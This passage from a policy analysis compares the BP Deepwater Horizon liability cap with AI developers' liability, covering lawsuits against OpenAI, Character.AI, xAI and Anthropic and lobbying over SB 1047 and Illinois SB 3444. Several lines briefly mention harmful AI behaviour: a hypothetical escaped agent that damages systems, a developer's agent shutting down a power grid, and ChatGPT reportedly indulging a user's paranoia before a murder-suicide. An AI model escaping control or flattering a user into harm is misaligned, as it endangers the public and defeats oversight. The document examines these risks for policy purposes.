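Offshore drilling provides a rare case of a catastrophe under a liability cap. On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was completing in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and began the largest accidental oil spill in history. Federal law capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million, and critics soon argued that the cap had made the company careless.

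### What the Oil Pollution Act made operators pay

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. As Ramseur (2011) explains in *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, the Act imposes strict liability. Whoever holds the lease or permit for an offshore well is liable for its spills, so victims don't have to work out which company made the mistake. Damages include harm to natural resources and lost profits, so a fishing business that loses its catch can claim. Negligence law, by contrast, usually gives the victims of a careless AI developer no claim for purely economic loss.

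The $75 million cap applied to these damages, but liability for stopping and cleaning up a spill was unlimited. Under Title 33 of the U.S. Code, an operator loses the cap if the spill was caused by gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule, even if a contractor was at fault. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the cleanup. States can add their own liability, though Louisiana law also sets limits, with similar exceptions.

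Operators in federal waters also had to prove that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil they might spill. The highest amount applied to any facility that could release more than 105,000 barrels. According to MIT Sloan (2024), government scientists estimated that BP's well released 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day. At that rate, it passed 105,000 barrels in about two days, and it flowed for almost three months.

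A trust fund could pay up to $1 billion per spill for costs above an operator's liability cap. Most of its money came from a tax on oil, which was 8 cents a barrel in 2010. Careful and careless companies paid the same rate, so the tax did not reward precautions, whereas Trout's proposed risk-based fee for AI developers would.

### What went wrong on the well

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up, traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and two contractors. BP was about to seal the well temporarily, and cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. BP used six centralizers instead of 21 to hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement could surround it. Halliburton supplied the cement, although the mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

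BP then sent home a team that could have examined the cement. That left one direct check, in which workers lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. The readings showed a leak, but staff from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, convinced themselves that the well was sealed. They then replaced heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater before installing another barrier.

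The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and seven saved time. The commission found no evidence that anyone had formally compared the risks, but it could not say whether anyone had knowingly accepted more danger to save money. The decision about centralizers, for example, was partly a mix-up. BP flew 15 more to the rig, but its engineers thought these were the wrong type and feared that they would catch on other equipment. One engineer wrote, "But, who cares, it's done, end of story," and added that the team would "probably be fine".

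Nothing in the commission's account of these decisions suggests that anyone involved was thinking about the liability cap. The cap could still have affected the decisions by influencing how much BP spent on training and supervision years earlier.

### Whether BP could rely on the cap

Brookings' *A Built-in Incentive for Oil Spills* argued that the cap subsidized drilling where spills would do the most damage and gave companies less reason to use safer but slower methods. It cited an analyst's estimate that even if an early attempt to plug the well had worked, the spill would have caused about $8 billion in economic damage, more than 100 times the cap. Popper's *Capping Incentives, Capping Innovation, Courting Disaster* suggested that the cap may have been instrumental in causing the disaster.

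BP had reason to expect a major spill to cost it more than $75 million, which weakens this argument. The cap never covered response costs, and BP's had passed $10 billion by early 2011. BP also had good reason to doubt that the cap would apply after a major blowout, since BP could lose its protection if it or a contractor caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule.

BP waived the cap. In June 2010 it agreed with the Obama administration to pay $20 billion in installments into a fund for victims, and it paid some claims that the Act didn't cover, such as those for harm to health. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap probably wouldn't have applied anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), BP and the other responsible companies paid a total of about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, including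 cleanup costs and fines as well as damages.

The waiver is weaker evidence of what BP's managers expected before the spill, because BP gave up the cap while oil was pouring into the Gulf, the whole country was watching, and the company wanted to keep drilling there. The table therefore shows how much the managers' expectations could have mattered. It assumes that a blowout would cause $10 billion of cleanup costs and $30 billion of other damage, and uses the risk formula from the earlier AI example.

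| Operator | Amount at stake | Spending on precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, no cap | $40 billion | $208 million | 0.25% |
| Can pay in full, expects a 20 percent chance that the cap will hold | $34 billion | $192 million | 0.29% |
| Can pay in full, certain that the cap will hold | $10.1 billion | $70 million | 1% |
| Can pay only $500 million, with or without the cap | $500 million | Nothing | 2% |

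An operator certain that the cap applied would cut its precautions by two thirds, while one that saw a 20 percent chance of it applying would cut them by only 8 percent. BP was probably closer to the second case, because so many things could cancel the cap, but nobody has published evidence of what its managers believed.

### Small operators

A company with $500 million would go bankrupt paying for the cleanup, so in a spill this large the cap saves it nothing. The cap matters more in a medium-sized spill. If cleanup cost $50 million and other damage came to $300 million, the company would owe $125 million with the cap and $350 million without it, and could pay either amount.

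Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues (2011) argue in *Deepwater Drilling* that, for catastrophic spills, a higher cap might barely affect small companies unless the government also required more insurance or proof of funds. They propose setting each well's cap at the full cost of the worst spill it could cause and requiring insurance up to that amount. The insurance requirement resembles the bonds that Texas required from onshore drillers, though for much larger sums.

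Opponents of higher limits replied that insurers couldn't provide enough coverage, and that small companies would have to leave the Gulf to the oil majors. The first objection looked weaker after September 2010, when the reinsurer Munich Re advertised coverage of $10 billion to $20 billion. To the second, supporters replied that a company that can't pay for the harm it might cause shouldn't be drilling. BP insured itself, so no outside insurer stood to lose money if BP's precautions were poor.

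Research on Gulf drilling between 1990 and 1998 found that the type of company did not affect the rate of safety and environmental incidents. If inability to pay makes companies careless, small operators should have had worse records. But most of those incidents were small enough for any operator to pay for, so the finding is weak evidence about precautions against a disaster.

### Other reasons for BP's carelessness

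BP had been careless where the offshore cap did not apply. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, recounts that federal investigators blamed years of cost-cutting, including a 25 percent budget cut in 1999 and another in 2005. A year after the explosion, a poorly maintained BP pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil.

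The refinery investigators also found that BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, more than the prevention of explosions. BP reported that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. Apparently it had improved much more at preventing frequent accidents, which showed up in its statistics every year, than at preventing rare disasters.

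Resources for the Future's *The Macondo Anniversary and Liability Caps* therefore calls the argument about incentives "overblown". It contends that reputational damage already gives companies a huge incentive to avoid such a spill, and that the real problem was how people thought about risk. In a reply, *Is Oil Spill Liability Useless*, one of Cohen's co-authors accepted that companies might not respond fully to greater liability but still wanted a much higher cap. The reply is more convincing on one point, because managers who think a blowout is ten times less likely than it is will spend too little on safety with or without a cap, but may still spend more when they have more to lose.

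The industry's neglect of spill response is harder to reconcile with the standard model. BP's exploration plan for the area named only one way to stop a blowout, a relief well, which would take months to drill. The National Commission also found that the major oil companies had put minimal resources into research on spill response. Yet they faced unlimited liability for cleanup, which had cost about $2 billion after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Once the Gulf spill began, engineers and entrepreneurs quickly developed several promising methods, so the difficulty of the problem does not fully explain the earlier lack of progress.

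The cap can't explain much of this neglect, because better response equipment would mainly have saved companies money they would have owed after a spill regardless of the cap. Companies may have thought a large spill too unlikely to prepare for. Each may also have hoped to benefit from research that a competitor paid for. Either way, uncapped liability didn't lead companies to take a precaution that looks obviously worthwhile in hindsight.

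Weak regulation made the problem worse. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, did not require the pressure test that BP's team misread. Its rules normally limited temporary cement plugs to 1,000 feet below the sea floor, but an official took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's request to put one at 3,300 feet. An operator could lose the liability cap for breaking a rule, so gaps in the rules also made the cap easier to keep.

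Contractors had less reason to worry about harm to the public, because the Act placed most of the liability for the well on the leaseholders. After a 2009 blowout off Australia, a government inquiry concluded that nobody had expected Halliburton, which also cemented that well, to do more than follow the operator's instructions. A recent mistake had, however, cost Transocean 11 days of extra work and more than £5 million. In December 2009, gas entered one of its North Sea rigs after a similar test wrongly indicated that the well was sealed. By the company's own account, its warning about the incident never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

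### What the accident data can show

The best test would compare the same operators before and after a change in the cap, but the $75 million limit stayed in place from 1990 until after the spill. Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden (2013), in *The impact of water depth on safety and environmental performance*, studied company-reported incidents on production platforms in the Gulf between 1996 and 2010. They found that incidents such as blowouts, injuries and spills were more common in deeper water, even after they accounted for a platform's age, output and number of wells.

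This shows that a fixed cap was becoming less suitable as companies moved into more dangerous places, but not that the cap caused accidents, since the cap was the same at every depth and deep water is harder to work in. Ramseur calculates that the cap would have needed to rise to about $125 million by 2011 to keep up with inflation, so its real value had fallen by 40 percent. Economists could in principle check whether operators became less careful as the cap lost value, but companies moved into deeper water over the same years, so the two effects would be difficult to separate.

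Tanker spills declined after the 1990 Act strengthened owners' liability, which makes tankers look more promising, but national totals can't show how much of the decline came from liability. The Congressional Research Service (2010) reports that both the number and the volume of spills fell between 1973 and 2007, a decline that had started before 1990. It credits the response to the *Exxon Valdez* with much of the fall in volume, but that response also required tankers to switch to double hulls, which can keep oil in when the outer hull breaks, and added new rules on preventing and preparing for spills.

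The caps rarely mattered for individual spills. The GAO, the federal government's audit office, counted 51 spills between 1990 and 2006 that cost at least $1 million each, for a total of $860 million to $1.1 billion, or about $20 million per spill. Ramseur reports that only ten of them led to claims on the trust fund for costs above a liability limit, so the owners in the other 41 apparently paid what they would have paid without a cap.

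In 2006 Congress tied the liability cap for large tankers to hull design, raising it from $1,200 per ton of the ship's size to $3,000 for single-hull ships and $1,900 for double-hull ships. The owner of a 95,000-ton tanker could reduce its maximum liability from $285 million to about $180 million by using a double hull. The lower cap rewards owners for a precaution that inspectors can easily verify, but it also leaves them with less to lose from mistakes that a double hull doesn't prevent, such as poor navigation.

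### The cap since 2010

In July 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to remove the cap for offshore facilities, but the Senate never voted on a similar bill. The National Commission also asked Congress to lift the cap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil spill panel calls for sweeping changes* (2011). Congress left it in place.

Increases since then have only adjusted the cap for inflation. The law had required such adjustments since 1990, but the government first applied one to offshore facilities more than four years after the spill, raising the cap to $133.65 million (Federal Register, 2014). The cap rose to $137.66 million in 2018, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *BOEM Adjusts Limit of Liability for Oil Spills in Federal Waters* (2023) announced an increase to $167.8 million, the most allowed without new legislation. The bureau's *Published Rules*, which lists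 regulations into May 2026, shows no later change. Liability for cleanup costs remains unlimited.

Congress has also raised the amount the trust fund can pay to $1.5 billion per spill. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. If the company responsible for another spill as costly as Deepwater Horizon could not pay, or kept its liability cap and refused to pay more, the unpaid costs would far exceed the fund's per-spill limit.

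### What carries over to AI developers

The oil cap shows that the size of a cap can be misleading when it doesn't cover every cost. In the $40 billion blowout, a $75 million cap that excludes cleanup costs leaves an operator liable for $10.1 billion, almost the same as a $10 billion cap on all costs. A bill to cap AI developers' liability could likewise leave some costs uncapped, such as those of shutting down an escaped agent and repairing the systems it had damaged.

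Exceptions for gross negligence and broken rules would also preserve some of the incentive. They would work best where regulators had written demanding rules, and rules for frontier AI are newer and less detailed than those for drilling were in 2010. A developer might comply with every rule and still skip an important test, just as BP could have skipped its pressure test without breaking a rule. Any fixed amount would need frequent review. The oil cap became outdated over 20 years as companies drilled deeper, and AI models are changing much faster than drilling did.

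BP's waiver of the liability cap is a less reliable guide to how AI developers would act. Everyone knew whose well was leaking, and BP needed the government's permission to keep drilling. A developer whose own agent had shut down a power grid might face similar pressure to pay more than the law required, and the richest developers could now afford a bill as large as BP's. But a developer would have little reason to waive a limit on its liability after a pandemic that nobody could trace to its model.

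Oil companies were unprepared for a large blowout even though they faced strict liability and it was clear who the defendant would be, so ordinary negligence law is unlikely to do better with an AI catastrophe. But AI developers talk about catastrophe far more than oil companies did before 2010, so they may be less likely to dismiss the risk.

The proposal by Cohen and colleagues to match each liability cap to the worst possible spill would be difficult to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate how much oil a well might release, and the amount in the ground sets an upper limit. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm an AI model might cause, and insurers could not cover the worst cases anyway.

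## What AI developers did when they were sued

No AI developer has yet had to pay damages for a catastrophe, but since 2024 families, states and authors have sued developers over suicides, sexual images and pirated books, and the developers have changed some of their products and practices. If a company makes a change soon after being sued, and similar companies that haven't been sued don't make it, the suit is a likely cause. The dates also show whether regulators, journalists or legislators had pressured the company first.

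### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on August 26. The company published a blog post the same day promising to do better at helping people in distress, as Belanger reports in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage* (2025). A week later it pledged to introduce parental controls within a month, including alerts to parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress, according to MLex's *OpenAI announces plan to launch parental controls within the month* (2025). On September 16 OpenAI announced a system for predicting users' ages, and on September 29, 34 days after the suit, it launched the controls.

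Age prediction took longer. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) dates its release to January 20, 2026, and notes that OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025.

ChatGPT had operated for almost three years without parental controls, so their arrival within five weeks of the suit was probably not a coincidence. But OpenAI was also under pressure from news coverage. The New York Times published its account of Adam Raine's death on the day his parents sued. 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification* notes that the Wall Street Journal had reported that month on a man who committed a murder-suicide after ChatGPT indulged his paranoia.

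On September 5 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, wrote to the company about the deaths. Six days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children from their chatbots. OpenAI announced age prediction the day Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee.

The money at stake in the Raine suit was small for OpenAI. If all eight suits had ended in awards of $50 million each, the total of $400 million would have been less than 0.1 percent of the $500 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2025. A ruling that made OpenAI liable to one family could have cost far more by encouraging thousands of others to sue. OpenAI estimated that month that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with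 explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The law of evidence also makes it easier for a company to improve safety after it is sued. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it had been negligent. OpenAI could therefore add safeguards without conceding the Raines' case.

It is less clear how much the changes protect teenagers. Parents can link their accounts to those of children aged 13 to 17, which turns on stronger filters and lets them disable some functions. But CHILD USA, an advocacy group, points out that parents have to opt in and that the system for detecting distress is imperfect. The controls don't help a teenager whose parents don't know about the problem and so never turn them on. Age prediction is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on parents. It also had a commercial use, since OpenAI's chief executive,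 Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would allow erotica for verified adults once it could separate them from children.

Customers had been pushing in the opposite direction. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), OpenAI had to change its GPT-5 model in August after users complained that it was less warm than its predecessor. Later that month the Raines alleged that the earlier model's warmth had encouraged their son to kill himself. When OpenAI introduced the parental controls, Belanger found users demanding to be treated like adults. In this case liability gave OpenAI a reason to take a precaution that many of its customers disliked.

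Companies outside the litigation made similar changes. Meta was not a defendant in the Raine suit, but after Reuters exposed its internal rules on chats with children, it said in late August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers. It announced parental controls in October. Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, said in December that it was working on ways to detect them.

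Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. These suits can't explain safeguards that OpenAI had introduced months earlier. But OpenAI now cites its protections for young users in its defense, so the safeguards have legal value whatever first prompted them.

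### Character.AI's ban on chat for minors

Character.AI's response to litigation has the longest record, though the company is not a frontier developer. Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. As the suit became public, Character.AI announced new protections for minors, including more prompts directing users to a suicide hotline. It continued to let minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

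Character.AI announced an end to those conversations on October 29, 2025, a year after the suit and five months after a judge let most of it proceed. In September more families had also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl who had killed herself, and the FTC had included Character.AI in its inquiry. On October 13 California's governor signed a law that lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that lack required safeguards. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

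The company attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators. The timing supports this explanation, since the company would probably have acted sooner if the Garcia suit alone had been enough. The explanation still deserves some skepticism, because a defendant has reason not to credit the people suing it. The suit may have had more effect indirectly, by producing the news coverage and Senate testimony that encouraged legislators to act.

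Character.AI could also afford the ban. Its chief executive said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, whereas a similar ban on a company's main customers would have closed the business. Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters in January 2026, although it was not a defendant in the Garcia suit.

Character.AI and Google settled the Garcia case that same month on undisclosed terms. In October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy, and in early December it reported that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Nobody has shown how much the litigation contributed to its collapse. The $32 million would be little to divide among families with unsettled claims and the company's other creditors, so it mattered to the plaintiffs that Google was also a defendant.

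### Grok's sexualized images

xAI introduced its first restrictions before the first lawsuits were filed. Its Grok chatbot, available through the social network X, offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's complaint as described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users soon began making fake sexual images of real people, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. One group estimated the total at about 3 million images.

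Within weeks, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, other countries opened investigations, and US lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. In early January, xAI restricted the image tools for non-paying users. In mid-January, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over such images that month, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026). The first proposed class action followed on January 23. More suits came in March, including one by the city of Baltimore. xAI might have expected lawsuits when it imposed its restrictions, but bans and possible removal from the app stores were more immediate dangers.

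MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* reports that the restrictions slowed but did not stop the production of abusive images. SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned investors in the prospectus for its public offering that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. The Jerusalem Post lists inquiries in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and France, where Musk ignored a summons from prosecutors.

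Customers put much less pressure on the company. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), the number of people using Grok's AI features each month rose from 89 million at the end of December to 117 million at the end of March. The number might have grown faster without the scandal, but there was no mass loss of customers like the one after the Tylenol poisonings.

Oregon and Virginia sued xAI on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that xAI removed safeguards that were standard in the industry to promote a lagging product, and claims that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Besides money, the states are demanding significant new protections, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (Duncan, 2026). A court can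 order a company to adopt such protections, and a cap on damages would not necessarily prevent it from doing so.

If Virginia is right about industry standards, xAI's competitors had already adopted the safeguards xAI lacked, without being sued over such images. The same tort law applied to all of them, so differences in liability can't explain why xAI took less care than the others. Its business strategy and Musk's preferences probably explain more. Greater liability might still have made xAI more careful.

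### How much of SpaceX's litigation reserve concerns Grok

SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that the company had set aside $530 million for all of its litigation at the end of 2025, with no separate figure for Grok. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, presents this reserve as a result of Grok's explicit images, but the prospectus doesn't support that reading.

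A company records such a reserve when it thinks a loss is probable and can reasonably estimate the amount. The $530 million was SpaceX's reserve on December 31, 2025, before the Grok suits listed in the prospectus were filed. This doesn't completely rule out Grok claims, because accounting rules can require a company to include a later claim about something it did before year-end. But other disputes could account for much of the total. A jury had awarded a patent holder $105 million against Twitter, now X, to which a judge added $67 million in interest, and the European Commission had fined X and related parties €120 million for unrelated breaches of its online platform rules. Together these come to roughly $310 million, though SpaceX is contesting both and doesn't disclose whether it has reserved money for either.

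The reserve then shrank while suits over Grok accumulated. It was $399 million at the end of March 2026 and $354 million in the quarterly report covered by MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy, patent and content moderation disputes alongside the Grok images. Payments in old cases could have offset new money set aside for Grok, but a large provision for the images would more likely have raised the total.

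Grok's share of the $530 million reserve is therefore unknown and probably small. Even if it is small, SpaceX may not expect to win, since a company can fear a large loss that it can't yet estimate. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, so even the full $530 million would not have strained the company. The reserve is poor evidence that liability for Grok's images has hurt xAI enough to change its behavior.

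### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest payment in these cases settled a copyright claim, not a safety claim. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading pirated books to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that it was lawful to train on books and to buy and scan printed books, but not to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

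Copyright law made Anthropic's exposure unusually easy to calculate. If a jury found the infringement willful, it could award up to $150,000 per book, or $75 billion in total, far more than the company could then have paid. Even the normal legal minimum of $750 per book would have cost $375 million.

The settlement changed little about how Anthropic obtains books, because the company had already changed its method. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic had become less keen on training with pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024, six months before the suit, it hired a former Google executive who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. It then spent millions of dollars buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. Under the settlement, Anthropic paid for the earlier downloads but didn't have to license the books it uses in the future.

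Anthropic's decision to buy and scan used books is the best evidence in the four cases that a frontier developer responds to liability, and it came before anyone sued. The response was incomplete, since Anthropic kept the pirated copies. Used books cost only a few dollars each, and scanning them let the company keep training at full speed. A precaution that delayed a model by months would be a much harder test of whether developers respond to liability.

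If a $10 billion cap had applied to copyright, it would have reduced Anthropic's maximum liability in the case by 87 percent.

### What the comparison can establish

The table compares the four cases. Its last row is a judgment based on the timing and the alternatives, and none of the companies has confirmed it.

| | OpenAI | Character.AI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Suicide, April 2025 | Suicide, February 2024 | Sexualized images, from December 2025 | Piracy of books, before 2024 |
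| First major suit | August 2025 | October 2024 | January 2026 | August 2024 |
| Main change | Parental controls, September 2025; age prediction, January 2026 | End of open-ended chat for minors, announced October 2025 | Limits on image tools, January 2026 | Buying and scanning books, from early 2024 |
| Timing | 5 weeks and 5 months after the suit | A year after the suit | First limits came before the suits | Before the suit |
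| Regulators and legislators | FTC inquiry and letter from two attorneys general, September 2025 | FTC inquiry, September 2025; California law and Senate bill, October 2025 | Bans and investigations, January 2026 | Little visible role |
| Press coverage | Heavy from the day of the suit | Heavy from the time of the suit | Heavy before the suits | Mostly after the suit |
| Competitors | Meta and Anthropic made similar changes | Meta stopped teenagers' access to characters in January 2026 | Had the safeguards already, according to Virginia | Most large developers also faced copyright suits |
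| Most likely cause | The suit and its publicity together | Legislators and regulators, with the suits in the background | Governments | Expected damages |

Four cases are too few to support a general estimate, and they are not a random sample. Plaintiffs sue when the harm is visible and the victim is sympathetic. Journalists and legislators also take an interest in such cases, so developers might have made some of the changes without a lawsuit.

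Companies that were not sued do not make a clean control group either. Meta can learn a great deal about its own liability from a suit against OpenAI, whereas a hospital in Ohio learns little from a patient's suit in Texas. Suppose the Raine suit led OpenAI to spend $10 million more on protecting teenagers and frightened Meta into spending $8 million more. Comparing the two companies would put the effect at $2 million, when the true total was $18 million. Changes at companies that nobody had sued could therefore be evidence that liability deters the whole industry, or equally that the changes were caused by the FTC, which questioned these companies at the same time.

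Internal documents could help separate these explanations, but settlements usually prevent them from becoming public. Alsup's account of Anthropic's reasons is available because he issued a detailed ruling before the case settled, and the settlement amount is public because a judge had to approve the agreement for a class of authors. Character.AI settled privately, so any discussion its executives had about whether lawsuits or legislators worried them more may never become public.

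### Precautions that nobody sued for

According to Axios, Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The record of data breaches is less encouraging than his comparison suggests, but the Raine case supports his view for everyday harm. There is almost no evidence about catastrophes, because no AI developer has caused one and almost nobody has paid damages for a near miss.

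Developers have nevertheless taken precautions against catastrophic misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. The first of its Mythos models was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, to let them fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

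Anthropic later made the restriction more selective. It explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products, released in November, use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

No lawsuit prompted these decisions, but fear of a future one might have, as it apparently did with the pirated books. A rough calculation suggests that this fear would not have been enough. If a general release of Mythos would have raised the risk of a $100 billion cyberattack by 1 percentage point, and victims would have had a 7 percent chance of holding Anthropic liable (the invented figure used earlier for a user's cyberattack), the release would have added $70 million to the company's expected damages. With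 liability capped at $10 billion, it would have added $7 million. If restricting the model cost Anthropic even 1 percent of its revenue from the third quarter of 2026, the company lost $168 million, more than twice the expected damages without a cap.

The company had other motives. Its founders say they fear this kind of misuse, and a major attack using its model could have brought government restrictions and driven away customers. Early access to a powerful model also helps win the trust of large businesses, so the restriction may have cost the company less money than it seems. OpenAI began vetting users for its own advanced cybersecurity tools in early 2026, also without being prompted by a lawsuit.

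These decisions support the argument that developers will take some precautions against catastrophe regardless of the law on damages, but they give less reason to rely on such precautions. Developers usually announce the restrictions they adopt but not those they reject, so the industry may look more careful than it is. Anthropic can also widen access to Mythos at any time, for instance if a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

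## What developers' lobbying over liability shows

Developers have also tried to shape liability law through letters to legislators, testimony and draft bills. Their spending on this suggests that they care about their liability, but it doesn't prove that liability makes them more careful, since a company can save money from a liability cap without changing any of its precautions.

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on precautions against the $100 billion accident and would certainly have to pay for the damage if it happened. If a $10 billion cap passes and the developer cuts its precautions to $69 million, it ends up $230 million better off. If its founders insist on keeping every precaution, the damages it expects to pay fall from $100 million to $10 million, so it ends up $90 million better off. The developer therefore has good reason to lobby for the cap whether or not the cap would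 make it less careful.

Lobbying can be profitable even when liability is too weak to affect precautions. With a 1 percent chance of being held liable, the same developer buys no precautions with or without the cap. But the cap would cut its expected damages from $20 million to $2 million, so a $5 million lobbying campaign would be a good investment. Lobbying is therefore evidence that developers notice liability, but weak evidence about how much their precautions change with it. The lawyers and policy staff who lobby also rarely decide how long to test a model.

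### Letters on California's SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The plans were meant to guard against catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Early versions of the bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone had suffered harm.

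In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators removed most of this early enforcement and focused on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. A court would then consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so companies needed room to experiment. Legislators adopted much of this in August, and Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

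Anthropic's letter endorsed deterrence through liability, with reasoning similar to Weil's. But a company that wanted the weaker of two constraints might have written the same letter. Liability may be the weaker one because Anthropic could not have paid more in damages after a catastrophe than it had, whereas a company can usually pay the full penalty for not running a required test.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta objected that companies could not publish their models' weights without taking on unacceptable legal liability. Meta's objection is more relevant to deterrence because it implies that companies would change their conduct by releasing fewer models openly. However, companies fighting a bill have reason to exaggerate its effects. Meta's objection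 also concerns only how many models companies would release openly, so it leaves open whether Meta would have tested its models more carefully.

### Two bills in Illinois

In 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have removed developers' liability for some catastrophes. According to PPC Land (2026), the bill covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model would be liable for such harm only if it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. The developer could redact parts of both documents.

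This shield protects developers more than a cap would. If an escaped model did $5 billion of damage, its developer would pay $1 billion under a $1 billion cap but nothing under SB 3444. If the damage were $900 million, the developer could owe the full amount under SB 3444. Once the damage was on course to exceed $1 billion, the developer would have no financial reason under tort law to contain it, unless a court would call its inaction reckless.

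Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plans. Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", since the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind. Recklessness generally means disregarding a risk one knows about, so the recklessness test would also reward a developer for not investigating its models.

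OpenAI didn't mention the cost of damages when it argued publicly for the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that federal rules were essential to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

The shield would have been worth little to OpenAI in Illinois alone, where about 4 percent of Americans live. If the bill had removed 4 percent of the exposure of the developer that spends $300 million on precautions, that developer would have cut its spending by only about $4 million. A precedent would have been worth more, and OpenAI told Munis it hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. The shield also would not have helped with the suits OpenAI then faced over individual suicides, so those suits can't directly explain its support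 for the bill.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The bill would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This liability would probably cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18.

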